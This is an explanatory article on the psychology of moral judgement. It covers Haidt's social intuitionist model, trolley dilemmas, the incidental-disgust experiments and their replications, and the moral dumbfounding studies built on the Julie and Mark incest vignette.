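# Moral blind spots: why moral intuitions resist deliberation, and what follows for ethical decisions

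## What moral intuition, deliberation and blind spots are

People judge most acts right or wrong almost as soon as they hear of them, and stopping to think often doesn't change the judgement. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about why this happens and whether it is a fault.

Suppose a friend tells you over lunch that her flatmate moved out with two weeks' notice and left her to pay the whole rent. You immediately think he behaved badly. Walking home, you try to be fair to him. He may have lost his job, or perhaps he did warn her and she has forgotten. But then he could have offered something towards the next month's rent, and she would surely have mentioned such an offer. When you get home, your opinion is the same as it was at lunch.

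You may have tested your verdict fairly by looking for an excuse, and kept it because you found none good enough. Or you may have settled on it at lunch and spent the walk finding arguments for it. The two could well feel the same to you, and they would look the same to anyone watching. Many studies of moral judgement are attempts to tell them apart.

### The basic terms

A moral intuition is a moral judgement that comes to mind at once, without awareness of the steps that led to it. This definition follows the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), which adds that the judgement comes with a feeling of good or bad, like or dislike. Haidt treats intuition and reasoning as two kinds of cognition, so intuition is not simply emotion. The main difference is that people who have an intuition are aware only of the result, while people who reason can follow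 at least some of the steps. A judgement is not irrational just because the person is unaware of the steps behind it. *Morality and Cognitive Science*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people do a lot of simple arithmetic unconsciously, and this does not make their sums less sound.

Psychologists often call intuition fast and deliberation slow. The lecture notes *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* define these words by effort rather than time, so that one process is faster than another if it makes fewer demands on attention, working memory and other scarce mental resources. The difference matters for experiments because an experimenter can either hurry people or give them unlimited time but occupy their attention with a second task, and it is an open question whether the two methods interfere with the same thing.

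Deliberation is conscious, effortful thinking about what is right, including weighing reasons and consequences. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) describes it as resolving through reflection what one is to do, so it mainly concerns the deliberator's own action. Most experiments instead ask people to judge a stranger in a story. Both count as deliberation, but findings about one may not apply to the other, since someone judging a stranger usually has nothing to lose by the answer. More deliberation is also not always better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* allows that explicit reasoning may be a poor way to reach an answer in some situations, including moral ones, and that in some emergencies even tacit reasoning may be a mistake.

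A moral blind spot is a wrong that a person, or a whole society, fails to notice or does not see as wrong. The term borrows from eyesight, and Ethical Systems' *Decision Making*, a guide to research on ethical conduct, takes the comparison seriously: human decision-making has gaps, much as the visual system does, and important parts of an ethical decision can fall into them. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, in *On Behavioral Ethics*, blame the failure of much ethics training on a false assumption, namely that people recognise an ethical dilemma when they meet one. Their own term, bounded ethicality, applies when a decision harms others in a way that clashes with the decision-maker's conscious beliefs. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Myopia* gives Major League Baseball as an example. For more than a decade players grew bigger and hit more home runs while revenues climbed, and the League did not see the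 steroid use behind it. (A league with climbing revenues also had a motive not to look, and from outside it is hard to separate failing to see from preferring not to.)

Blind spots pose a different problem for deliberation than mistaken intuitions do. Someone who feels that an act is wrong has a question to think about, but a person who hasn't noticed a moral issue has no reason to start deliberating, even when given more time.

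### The taboo story and the trolley

Researchers cannot easily observe moral judgments in everyday life, such as when someone hears about a bad flatmate, so they write short stories and ask people to judge what the characters did. Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of story.

One method is the harmless taboo story, which describes an act that most people find repellent, but without the usual harms. In the best-known example, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling in France during their college holidays, decide one night to make love. She is already taking birth control pills, and he uses a condom as well. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer. Haidt then asks whether it was OK. The contraception is meant to rule out the worry about a disabled child, and the closeness the worry that the two will damage each other. Other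 stories from the same line of research concern eating one's dead pet dog and cleaning a toilet with the national flag. The reasoning is that if people still condemn the act once the harms are gone, the harms were probably not their reason for condemning it. This works only so far as participants believe the story. A reader who doubts that Julie and Mark could come out of it unhurt still has a reason to object, whatever the story says.

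The other is the sacrificial dilemma, in which harming one person would save several others. It began in philosophy, when Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway trolley who can avoid hitting five workmen on the track only by steering onto a spur and killing one workman there. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) replaced the driver with a passer-by and added a companion case, and experimenters adopted both cases.

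In Switch, a bystander sees a trolley heading for five people and can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the bystander is on a bridge above the track beside a very large man, and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path. Both actions would kill one person to save five. Yet Thomson thought it was permissible to throw the switch, while everyone she asked about Footbridge said it was not permissible to push the man.

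Later samples have been less unanimous about Footbridge, but the gap between the cases has held up very well. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in Switch and 51% in Footbridge, and support was higher for Switch in every country. The visitors had chosen to take part, and the researchers estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men, so the ordering is more reliable than the percentages. Awad and colleagues point to two differences that could explain the gap. The large man's death is the means of saving the five, whereas the workman's death on the side track is only a foreseen side effect. Footbridge also requires physical contact with the victim.

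Accepting the harm because it saves more people is called a utilitarian response, after the moral theory that the right act is the one with the best overall results. Rejecting the harm even though it would save more people is called a deontological response, after theories that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. In practice the coding is simple. *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents’ Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, for instance, codes "yes, morally acceptable" as utilitarian and "no" as deontological.

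These labels describe answers, not the thinking that produced them, and forgetting this has caused many problems in the literature. Someone may approve of pushing the man because they want to save the five, or because pushing people off bridges does not bother them much, and researchers record the same "yes" in both cases. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* includes a version of Switch with one workman on each track, where throwing the switch saves no lives on balance. A participant who approves even there cannot be going by the number of lives saved. Bertram Gawronski and his co-workers, whose warning appears in *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, would call a judgement utilitarian only after a researcher has shown that it is sensitive to consequences, and deontological only after a researcher has shown that it is sensitive to moral norms.

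Thomson shows that a deontological response need not be unthinking. She argued at length that the bystander in Switch merely redirects an existing threat, by means that do not in themselves infringe anyone's rights, whereas shoving a man infringes his rights even if he comes to no harm. Whether or not one accepts this argument, it is deliberation, and it concludes that the man should not be pushed off the bridge.

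### From Kohlberg to the intuitionist turn

For much of the later twentieth century, psychologists assumed that people reach moral judgements mainly by reasoning, a view called rationalism. Its leading proponent was Lawrence Kohlberg. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) describes his core sample as 72 boys from Chicago aged 10, 13 and 16. Kohlberg told them about Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. One drug might save her, but the druggist charges ten times what it costs him to make, and Heinz cannot afford it, so he breaks in and steals it. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

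Kohlberg scored the reasons a boy gave rather than whether he said yes or no. He sorted these reasons into six stages, which run from fear of punishment, through loyalty to family and to the social order, up to universal principles of justice. A child at the lowest stage and an adult at the fourth may both say that Heinz was wrong because stealing is against the law, but only the adult can explain what laws do for a society. Kohlberg believed that people move up the stages by thinking about moral problems themselves, especially when discussion with others exposes a gap in their position.

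Criticism mounted in the 1980s, notably from Carol Gilligan, who objected to the all-male sample. The larger break came with Haidt's 2001 article, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a turning point. Haidt proposed that intuition causes most moral judgements and that reasoning mostly justifies them to others afterwards. This revived an idea of David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who traced moral judgement to sentiment. Haidt offered it as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact, and he stated explicitly that it described how people judge, not how they should. In the same period, Joshua Greene used sacrificial dilemmas to argue that emotional reactions and cost-benefit reasoning compete to determine moral judgements.

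Few researchers now hold either extreme position. According to the encyclopedia, the dominant view is a hybrid in which people make many everyday judgements instantly but can also reason their way to new ones when a situation is unfamiliar and difficult, and sometimes when they meet a direct argument against what they believe. This view doesn't specify how often such reasoning happens, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

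### What would count as a better decision

Kohlberg judged that someone's moral thinking had improved if it had moved up a stage. But the top of his scale is based on a particular conception of justice, which Crain traces to Immanuel Kant and John Rawls, and a person who rejects that conception has no reason to accept the ranking.

Scoring people by how readily they sacrifice one to save five would run into the same difficulty. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers report the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Of the 1,740 who responded on Footbridge, 56% accepted or leaned towards not pushing the man and 22% accepted or leaned towards pushing him. On Switch, the survey's comparison with an earlier one puts the 2020 figures at 67% for turning the trolley and 21% against. A psychologist who marks "push" as the correct answer is therefore taking the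 less popular side of an open dispute, although philosophers' majority view does not settle what is right. Neither the utilitarian nor the deontological response is correct by default.

Four tests can help us judge whether moral thinking has improved, even if they can't show that it is correct. We can use them without first settling which moral theory is right.

The most basic test of deliberation is whether it changes the judgement at all. If people give the same answer after ten minutes as after ten seconds, deliberation has not altered their verdicts, though it may have given them better reasons or more confidence. A changed judgement is not necessarily an improvement, because people can also argue themselves into a worse one.

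A more demanding test is whether the judgement depends less on features that everyone agrees are irrelevant, such as wording or the order of the cases. The standard example is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 for certain; the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Participants preferred the certain option by three to one. Others read the same options in terms of deaths, so that "200 will be saved" became "400 will die", and their preference was almost exactly the reverse. At least one of the two patterns must be mistaken, even if we don't know which. The same is true when there is an order effect, a change in judgement caused only by the order in which cases are presented. The test's weakness is that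 anyone with a simple enough rule can easily be consistent, so a fanatic may pass it.

A moral judgement can also be checked against the person's own stated standards. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel describe an experiment in which people who had divided a resource unfairly in their own favour rated the act as less objectionable than did people who watched someone else do it. Finding fault with this requires no outside theory of fairness, only that the same standard apply to both. People can close such a gap between standards and behaviour by behaving better, but unfortunately they can also lower the standard until their behaviour meets it.

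For that reason, conduct needs a separate test of whether people become more honest or fairer to others in what they do. This test has some moral content, because it assumes that honesty and fairness are good. Very few moral theories would deny that in ordinary cases, and the assumption is far weaker than a ruling on Footbridge. The conduct test is also the hardest of the four to satisfy with words alone, since someone can give an admirable answer about Heinz and still cheat on an expense claim.

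### Some statistical terms

An effect size, written g or d, is the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations, a unit of how widely scores vary. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small. If scores follow a bell curve, it means the average member of the higher group scores higher than about 58% of the lower group.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of a study. When Awad and colleagues compared countries, they found a correlation of 0.67 between how easily people there form new relationships and how often they endorse the sacrifice in Switch, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.85. The link could be anywhere from moderate to very strong.

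A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, normally giving more weight to the more precise studies. If journals have mostly published studies that found an effect, that estimate will be too high. Preregistration means that researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, so that they cannot quietly pick whichever analysis worked.

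## The theory that judgement comes first and reasons after

Haidt's social intuitionist model, proposed in 2001, holds that people usually make a moral judgement first and find reasons for it afterwards. For example, someone might form a bad opinion of a friend's flatmate at lunch and then build a case against him on the walk home. Haidt compares a person reasoning in this way to a lawyer defending a client, whereas rationalists such as Kohlberg saw the reasoner as closer to a judge, who weighs the evidence before deciding.

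Haidt warns against reading the theory as a claim that moral reasoning does nothing. His model has six links, four of which involve reasoning, and three of those four can change what somebody thinks. The important distinction is between reasoning that changes the reasoner's own mind and reasoning that changes someone else's.

### The six links

The flatmate's case can involve all of the links. Your friend says that the flatmate left with two weeks' notice, and you feel at once that he behaved badly. This direct step from hearing about an event to judging it is the intuitive judgement link.

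If you think about it any further, the next step is post hoc reasoning, a search for arguments to support the verdict you already have. On the walk home you asked whether he might have lost his job, which looks fair-minded. But Haidt would expect you to put more effort into rebutting that excuse than into finding it, and to stop once you had a coherent story.

That evening you tell your sister about it and give her your reasons. Haidt calls this reasoned persuasion. He thinks it seldom works, and that when it does, it works by giving the listener a new intuition rather than through the logic of the argument. Your reasons might persuade your sister by making her imagine opening the bill for the whole rent.

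Social persuasion works without arguments, because people tend to agree with those they like. If your friend thinks badly of a man, that alone pulls you towards thinking badly of him too. In Haidt's example, a friend tells you how a man called Robert mistreated her, and you feel little need to wonder what good reasons he might have had. You think harder about his reasons if he is also your friend.

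These four links are the core of the model. Haidt adds two more, through which people can change their own minds in private, but he thinks both are rare.

One is reasoned judgement, in which someone overrides an intuition by logic alone. You might recall that the two flatmates had agreed on two weeks' notice, and conclude that he did nothing wrong. Haidt expects this mainly when the first intuition is weak and the person has plenty of spare mental capacity. If the intuition is strong, he expects it to persist despite the reasoning, so you would say the man was within his rights but still dislike him.

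The other is private reflection, in which thinking about a case sets off a second intuition that conflicts with the first. You picture yourself in the flatmate's place, out of work and unable to pay, and feel sorry for him. You may then go with whichever feeling is stronger, or use a principle to choose between them. Reasoning affects the judgement here, partly by producing the new feeling.

### Haidt's four reasons

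Haidt had four reasons for doubting that reasoning causes most moral judgements. The most general is that people evaluate things very quickly. A pleasant or unpleasant word, face or photograph affects how quickly people evaluate the next thing they see, even when the next thing appears within a quarter of a second. People who watch a stranger for as little as five seconds form almost the same impression as people who watch for much longer. But slower reasoning could still revise a fast first reaction, so speed alone doesn't establish whether reasoning causes most moral judgements.

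Haidt also argued that when people do reason, they often want a particular answer, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, students with strong opinions about the death penalty read research on both sides. They accepted the findings that suited them and scrutinised the others much more closely. The motive can also be social. In another experiment, people expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose views they knew. Before the conversation began, they shifted their own stated attitudes towards the partner's.

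Another reason is that people often do not know what caused their own responses, and make up causes that sound plausible. In post hoc rationalisation, people construct reasons for a judgement after making it and mistake those reasons for its cause. Nisbett and Schachter gave some participants a placebo pill and told them that it would produce the same symptoms as an electric shock. These participants then tolerated four times as much shock as people who had taken no pill, apparently because they blamed the pill for their pounding hearts. Only a quarter of them reported making this connection. One of the others suggested that building radios at 13 or 14 had perhaps made shocks familiar.

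Haidt saw something similar in how children explain their moral judgements. A young child may say that hitting is wrong because the hitter will get into trouble. But young children also say that hitting is wrong even when nobody punishes it, so punishment cannot be their whole reason. Adults sometimes cannot give even a bad reason but keep the judgement anyway, which is called moral dumbfounding.

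The last reason concerns conduct. People who do well on tests of moral reasoning behave somewhat better, but they also tend to have higher IQs, and once researchers allow for intelligence the connection looks weak and inconsistent. Psychopaths can know the rules and understand the harm they cause without caring about it. This is the weakest of the four reasons as an argument about judgement. A psychopath who knows that stealing from a friend is wrong, and steals anyway, lacks a motive to behave well, which tells us little about how other people come to think stealing is wrong.

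Much of this evidence has nothing to do with morality. Haidt acknowledges that earlier research had established each of the four core links in some kind of judgement, though not necessarily in moral judgement. The step from misjudging why you tolerated an electric shock to misjudging why you blame a flatmate is an argument by analogy. The analogy may well be right, but it needed testing on moral judgements.

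### Does added disgust make people condemn more?

One way to test this theory is to change what people feel without changing the facts of the case. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) did this with hypnosis in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*. They told highly hypnotisable people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, and to forget the instruction afterwards. The word was "take" for half of the groups and "often" for the rest. The participants then rated six short stories of wrongdoing, three of which contained their word. In one story, a corrupt congressman either "will take bribes from" the tobacco lobby or "is often bribed by" it.

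The 45 people who had forgotten the instruction gave an average wrongness rating of 73.9 out of 100 when the story contained their word and 64.7 when it did not. A second experiment, with 63 such people, found a smaller gap, 73.4 against 69.6, which was statistically significant on one of two tests.

The second experiment also included a story with no wrongdoing in it. Dan, a student council representative, tries to choose discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. When the text contained the disgust word, the average wrongness rating for his behaviour rose from 2.7 to 14.0. One participant explained, "It just seems like he's up to something." Another thought him a "popularity-seeking snob". This is among the clearest examples of post hoc rationalisation, because the experimenters had planted the real cause of the judgement and knew that it had nothing to do with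 Dan.

Still, 14 out of 100 is close to "not at all morally wrong", and participants condemned the bribery and the shoplifting even without hypnotically induced disgust. The extra disgust mostly made people a little harsher about acts they already thought wrong.

Many researchers then tried other sources of disgust, including foul smells, dirty desks and a lavatory scene from the film *Trainspotting*. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 such studies, 19 of them unpublished. In all of them the disgust was incidental, meaning that it came from something other than the act being judged. The average effect was d = 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. If scores are normally distributed, the average disgusted participant judged more harshly than only about 54% of the comparison group.

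Even that estimate may be too high. The published studies had an average effect of 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, which suggests that journals had favoured positive results. When Landy and Goodwin used a statistical correction for studies that seemed to be missing from the published record, the estimate fell to −0.01, though such corrections are rough because they rely on assumptions about unseen results. Many of the methods could also produce an effect without disgust. For example, someone seated at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter and give harsher ratings as a result. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat 0.11 as an upper limit. They calculate that a simple two-group experiment would need about 2,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

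By their conversion, the two hypnosis experiments had effects of 0.53 and 0.25, well above the average. Disgusting tastes and smells gave the most promising results, with an average effect of 0.37. But that average relied on an experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) with only 54 participants, in which people who drank a bitter herbal tonic gave much harsher moral ratings than people who drank water or fruit punch. Its effects, 1.09 and 1.22, were very large for this field.

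Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 participants. People found the tonic disgusting, rating it 5.8 out of 7, compared with 1.4 for water. Average wrongness ratings were 70.7 after the tonic, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink. For both comparisons, the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.30 in either direction. One of their analyses found that the tonic group judged significantly more harshly than the water group, and the gap was clearest among people who had not guessed the study's purpose. But among these people, those given the sweet drink judged just as harshly, so disgust is a poor explanation for the gap.

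*The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* (2016) tested 1,412 people in two samples and found neither a general effect of disgust nor one that depended on how closely people attend to their own bodies. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* found that disgust did not lead people to condemn neutral actions like Dan's.

Some evidence supports the other side. *Moral Offense or Stomachache*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes research in which ginger, a remedy for nausea, affected judgements of acts that defile one's own body, but not of other wrongs. People who are easily disgusted also tend to judge more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (*Specificity Versus Generality*, 2022) found a correlation of 0.23 across 72,443 people. But this correlation doesn't show that disgust makes people stricter. Landy and Goodwin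 point out that strict people may notice more to be disgusted by, such as a neighbour who doesn't clean up after his dog.

Disgust unrelated to the act being judged therefore has little or no effect on moral judgement. This weakens the claim that feeling drives judgement, because the disgust experiments had been its best direct evidence. It does much less to weaken the claim that judgement usually comes before reasoning, since an intuition could come from a quick, unconscious reading of who did what to whom. People may also be good at ignoring a nasty taste while relying heavily on the disgust or anger that the act itself arouses.

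The evidence on those feelings is mixed. Haidt reports that for stories about harmless taboo violations, how much watching the act would bother people predicted their condemnation better than their beliefs about harm did. Landy and Goodwin describe a later study by Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman in which people judged a case where incest was the only way to prevent a serious harm. Beliefs about which choice would do less harm predicted those judgements better than the strength of people's disgust and sympathy did. The results may differ because the taboo stories deliberately leave out harm, which gives beliefs about harm less chance to affect judgements.

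### Where do the intuitions come from?

Other critics accept that people judge quickly but argue that earlier reasoning shapes these fast, automatic intuitions. Pizarro and Bloom (2003) make this case in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*. For example, a woman might decide, after a year of reading and argument, that eating meat is wrong, and ten years later feel immediate revulsion at the sight of a butcher's window. An experimenter who timed her response would rightly record an intuition, but her reasoning a decade ago is part of the explanation. Experiments that measure only the moment of judgement miss this earlier reasoning.

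Pizarro and Bloom also point to evidence from outside the laboratory that people actively reason when they face real moral dilemmas. Someone deciding whether to put a parent into a care home may go over it for weeks. Haidt's examples are mostly of people judging what others have done, and it would not be surprising if they thought harder about what to do themselves. (More thought is not necessarily more honest thought, since they also have more at stake.)

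Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, disputes the first link. Haidt had cited stereotyping as a case in which perceiving a person leads automatically to a judgement. Fine replies with experiments in which people stopped the process. In one, Thompson and colleagues put certain personality traits into participants' minds and then asked for their impressions of someone. The traits influenced most participants' impressions. Those who had a reason to be accurate could resist this influence, but only if they did not have to rehearse digits as well. Since rehearsing digits interfered, the resistance must have taken conscious effort.

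In another experiment, participants listened to an elderly woman called Hilda describing herself. Those who expected to work with her for a cash prize described her in less stereotyped terms than the others did. They were also slower to switch off a light bulb that kept coming on while she talked, a sign that they were paying her more attention.

Fine adds that this kind of effort may eventually become unnecessary. Many people notice that they react to members of some group in ways they think they should not. Those with little prejudice feel guilty about it, and on one theory the guilt makes them watch for similar situations and correct themselves. With repetition, the corrected response could become automatic. If so, an instant judgement can result from earlier reasoning that no longer needs to be done consciously. This would not settle whether such intuitions deserve more trust.

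Fine's evidence has the same weakness as much of Haidt's, because it comes mainly from people's impressions of others rather than their judgements about right and wrong. It also shows what people can do when an experimenter gives them a motive and leaves their attention free, which may not be what they usually do.

Haidt answered Pizarro and Bloom in the same year with *The Emotional Dog Does Learn New Tricks*. He accepted that people can reshape their intuitions and sometimes reason through hard choices, but he doubted they do so often in everyday life. According to Fine, he still held in 2004 that private reasoning usually changes judgements only in unusual settings, such as formal interviews, or in unusual people, such as philosophers.

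The two sides agree on most of the mechanism but disagree about how often each part of it operates. Haidt said that people rarely change their minds by thinking alone, but he never said how rarely. If one person in ten did so, he could call that rare, and his critics could call it proof that private reasoning matters. Haidt could accept the critics' strongest point fairly easily. He already held that upbringing and conversation shape intuitions, so he would only need to add that a person's own past reasoning occasionally does too. But he couldn't reconcile his model with evidence that ordinary people regularly reason themselves out of strong intuitions.

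### What should happen when someone stops to think alone?

Suppose you lie awake that night thinking about the flatmate, with nobody to talk to. If Haidt is right, you will probably still blame him in the morning, and you will be able to explain your reasons more fluently.

Haidt allows for exceptions. Your verdict might change if your first reaction was weak, or if imagining the man's situation made you feel for him. You would have the best chance of reasoning freely if you had time and energy, wanted the right answer, and had no prior view or friendship to protect. Haidt suspects that experiments with unemotional, made-up stories create just these conditions, and so exaggerate how much people reason in ordinary life. That worry is fair, but it also gives him a way to discount results he doesn't like.

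Even when intuitions conflict, he expects people to stop thinking early. Abortion may feel wrong to someone thinking about the fetus and right when their attention moves to the woman. They go back and forth, building a case for each side, until one feels right.

Some of Haidt's predictions differ clearly from a rationalist's. If a second task distracts people while they judge, he expects them to give worse justifications but the same judgements, while a rationalist would expect the judgements to suffer as well. He also lists signs that reasoning came after the verdict: people take longer to produce a first reason than to judge, they try to change the facts of the story or bring in side issues, and they hardly change their judgement when the facts change a great deal.

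The last of these is the most useful, because you can use it to distinguish a fair hearing from a search for arguments, which you can't do from an unchanged verdict alone. Suppose your friend messages you to say that he had paid his half of the next three months' rent before he left. If you blamed him because of the unpaid rent, you no longer have grounds to blame him. If you start looking for another fault, such as his not doing the washing-up, Haidt is probably right that your judgement came before your reasons.

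## Judgements people keep without being able to defend them

In moral dumbfounding, people keep a moral judgement even after their reasons for it are gone. This looks like strong evidence that reasons did little to produce the judgement, since a judgement that rests on reasons should weaken without them. Researchers have argued for years about how often dumbfounding happens and whether people who say they have no reason really have none.

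### The interview about Julie and Mark

The term comes from *Moral dumbfounding*, an interview study by Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000). The interviewer gave students at the University of Virginia the story of Julie and Mark, the brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday, and asked whether it was OK. When a student said no and gave a reason, the interviewer played devil's advocate. The interviewer answered concerns about inbreeding by noting that the couple had used two kinds of contraception, and concerns about emotional damage by noting that the story described none. The interviewer also argued that an act is not wrong just because it is disgusting.

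Haidt reports that many students ended up saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." At the start, 20% of the students thought the siblings had done nothing wrong, and by the end 32% did.

The study had only 30 participants according to *It's wrong but I can't explain why!* (McHugh, 2018), or 31 according to other accounts, so the rise from 20% to 32% represents about four people. Lund University issued the study as a departmental report, and it never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Yet for almost two decades it was the only direct evidence for a phenomenon that psychologists and philosophers often discussed.

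The 68% figure includes every student who still condemned the siblings at the end, including any who thought the argument had not refuted their reasons. The share who were dumbfounded may therefore be lower.

### Did the students believe the story?

The interviewer's replies work only if the act was harmless, and the students had only the story's assurances that it was. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable they found these assurances, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them. Every student rated at least one assurance at 40 or lower.

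A student who thinks the siblings will come to regret it has an ordinary reason to object, but why the student would give that reason up is less obvious. To find out, Royzman and colleagues ran their own version of the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. These students could choose from a list of harms and add their own reasons. The interviewer then recited a short speech, ending with the statement that no harm had occurred or would occur.

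None of the 19 disapproving students who heard the speech changed their verdict, but most dropped their reasons. The average number they chose from the list fell from about two to 0.3. At some point in the interview, 15 of the 21 said they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, which met the original study's standard for being dumbfounded.

Yet when the interviewer asked directly, all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the mismatch to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Some could not say why they had withdrawn them. Most said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

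Students dropped reasons that the speech had not addressed. Telling someone that nothing went wrong does not answer the objection that something could have gone wrong, or that incest is wrong in itself. Ten students had appealed to a rule against incest, and seven of them later said they had no strong reason. This is good evidence that the interview itself can keep people from giving reasons they have.

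Royzman and colleagues then tried to count how many people had no reason at all for their judgement. They surveyed 53 students three times over about six weeks. To qualify, a student had to believe that the siblings came to no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if somebody gets hurt. Fourteen students met both conditions. Ten of them saw nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, and four condemned it.

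The researchers interviewed these four. One woman changed her verdict, and another gave up the principle that only harm matters. One man explained that he had been reporting society's view rather than his own. The other man accepted that his answers conflicted but did not change any of them, so one person in 53 was dumbfounded.

This result does not establish whether the students believed in the harm before they reached their verdict. A person who has already decided that incest is wrong may find it hard to believe that it could turn out well. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but reply that the students sincerely held these beliefs and so did have reasons. That is a fair reply to the claim that the students had no reasons, though it does not show that the reasons led to the verdict.

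### Agreeing with a reason and judging because of it

Suppose you tell your sister about your friend's flatmate, and she says that he never did the washing-up either. You sincerely agree, but you already blamed him at lunch, before anyone had mentioned the washing-up.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020), object in this way to the count of one in 53. People often endorse a reason that fits their verdict when a researcher offers it, whether or not that reason played any part in their judgement. McHugh and colleagues also criticise the final interviews, because pointing out a contradiction and inviting someone to revise their answers puts them under social pressure to look consistent. That pressure may have removed some cases of dumbfounding as well as created others. Before those interviews the count was four in 53, which is significantly more than zero,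 whereas one in 53 is not.

McHugh and colleagues ran three online studies with 723 people in total. Participants read a story about siblings, explained their verdict in their own words and then read several rebuttals. They then chose one of three answers: "There is nothing wrong with what the siblings did", "It is wrong and I can give a valid reason", or "It is wrong but I can't think of a reason". The researchers counted only participants who chose the last answer as dumbfounded.

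They then applied different tests for whether a participant had a reason and should be left out of the count. Royzman's test excludes anyone who agrees, when asked, that the act may do harm or that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. The first stricter test excludes people only if they had also mentioned that principle when explaining their verdict. To be excluded under the strictest test, people who appeal to harm must also apply the principle consistently, by condemning boxing, contact sports and potentially harmful activities in general.

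| People excluded from the count | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Those who agreed with a principle | 0 of 14 (0%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Those who agreed with it and mentioned it | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
| As above, but harm must also be applied consistently | not tested | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

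The best argument for a stricter test is that, in each study, more than half of the people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour had agreed with at least one of the principles (66 out of 125 in the largest study). Under Royzman's test, these people count as having a reason to condemn an act that they did not condemn, so agreeing with a principle is not enough to show that a judgement rests on it.

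But the principle may still play a part when people do condemn the act. Two people might both expect the siblings to regret what they did, but one thinks this is the siblings' own business while the other thinks it makes the act wrong. The same belief is then a reason for the second person's verdict and makes no difference to the first person's.

The consistency test is harder to defend. Only one participant in the second study passed it, so it disqualified almost every appeal to harm. But someone can consistently object to risking a lifelong family relationship for a night's fun without objecting to boxing, where both fighters have trained for the risk and a referee can stop the fight. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may be using narrower principles about particular kinds of harm.

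The rate of dumbfounding over this story could therefore be between almost zero and about a fifth, depending on what counts as having a reason. Even a fifth is far lower than the original interviews suggested. But people also seldom changed their minds. In the largest study, only 42 of the 502 participants moved between "wrong", "neutral" and "right" after reading the rebuttals, and five of those moved from "wrong" to "right".

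### Acts that could have done harm

Most people would blame a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone, because the driver could easily have killed somebody. Julie and Mark may have been lucky in the same way, since they could not know beforehand that the night would bring them closer. The devil's advocate's reply that no harm was done therefore doesn't answer anyone who objects to the risk.

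Researchers have tested this idea online, using a milder version of the story in which Julie and Mark are first cousins. Some participants read about three ways the night could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing or the family finding out. Others read about three trivial differences, such as the cabin being in the mountains. The first group rated the act 5.0 out of 7 for wrongness and the second group 4.6, an effect size of 0.23. Drawing attention to risk therefore made people judge only slightly more harshly. But some people may already have had the risk in mind, which would weaken the reminder's effect, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the original condemnation came from fear of what might have happened.

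### Other countries and other stories

The studies of dumbfounding described so far used mainly Western participants. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, tested Chinese students, Indian graduates and a mixed group mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. In the Chinese sample that read several stories, 17% said that the siblings' behaviour was wrong but that they could not think of a reason, as did 18% of the Indian sample. These rates are close to those in the table. The researchers left out the incest story for the third group because it might have caused offence.

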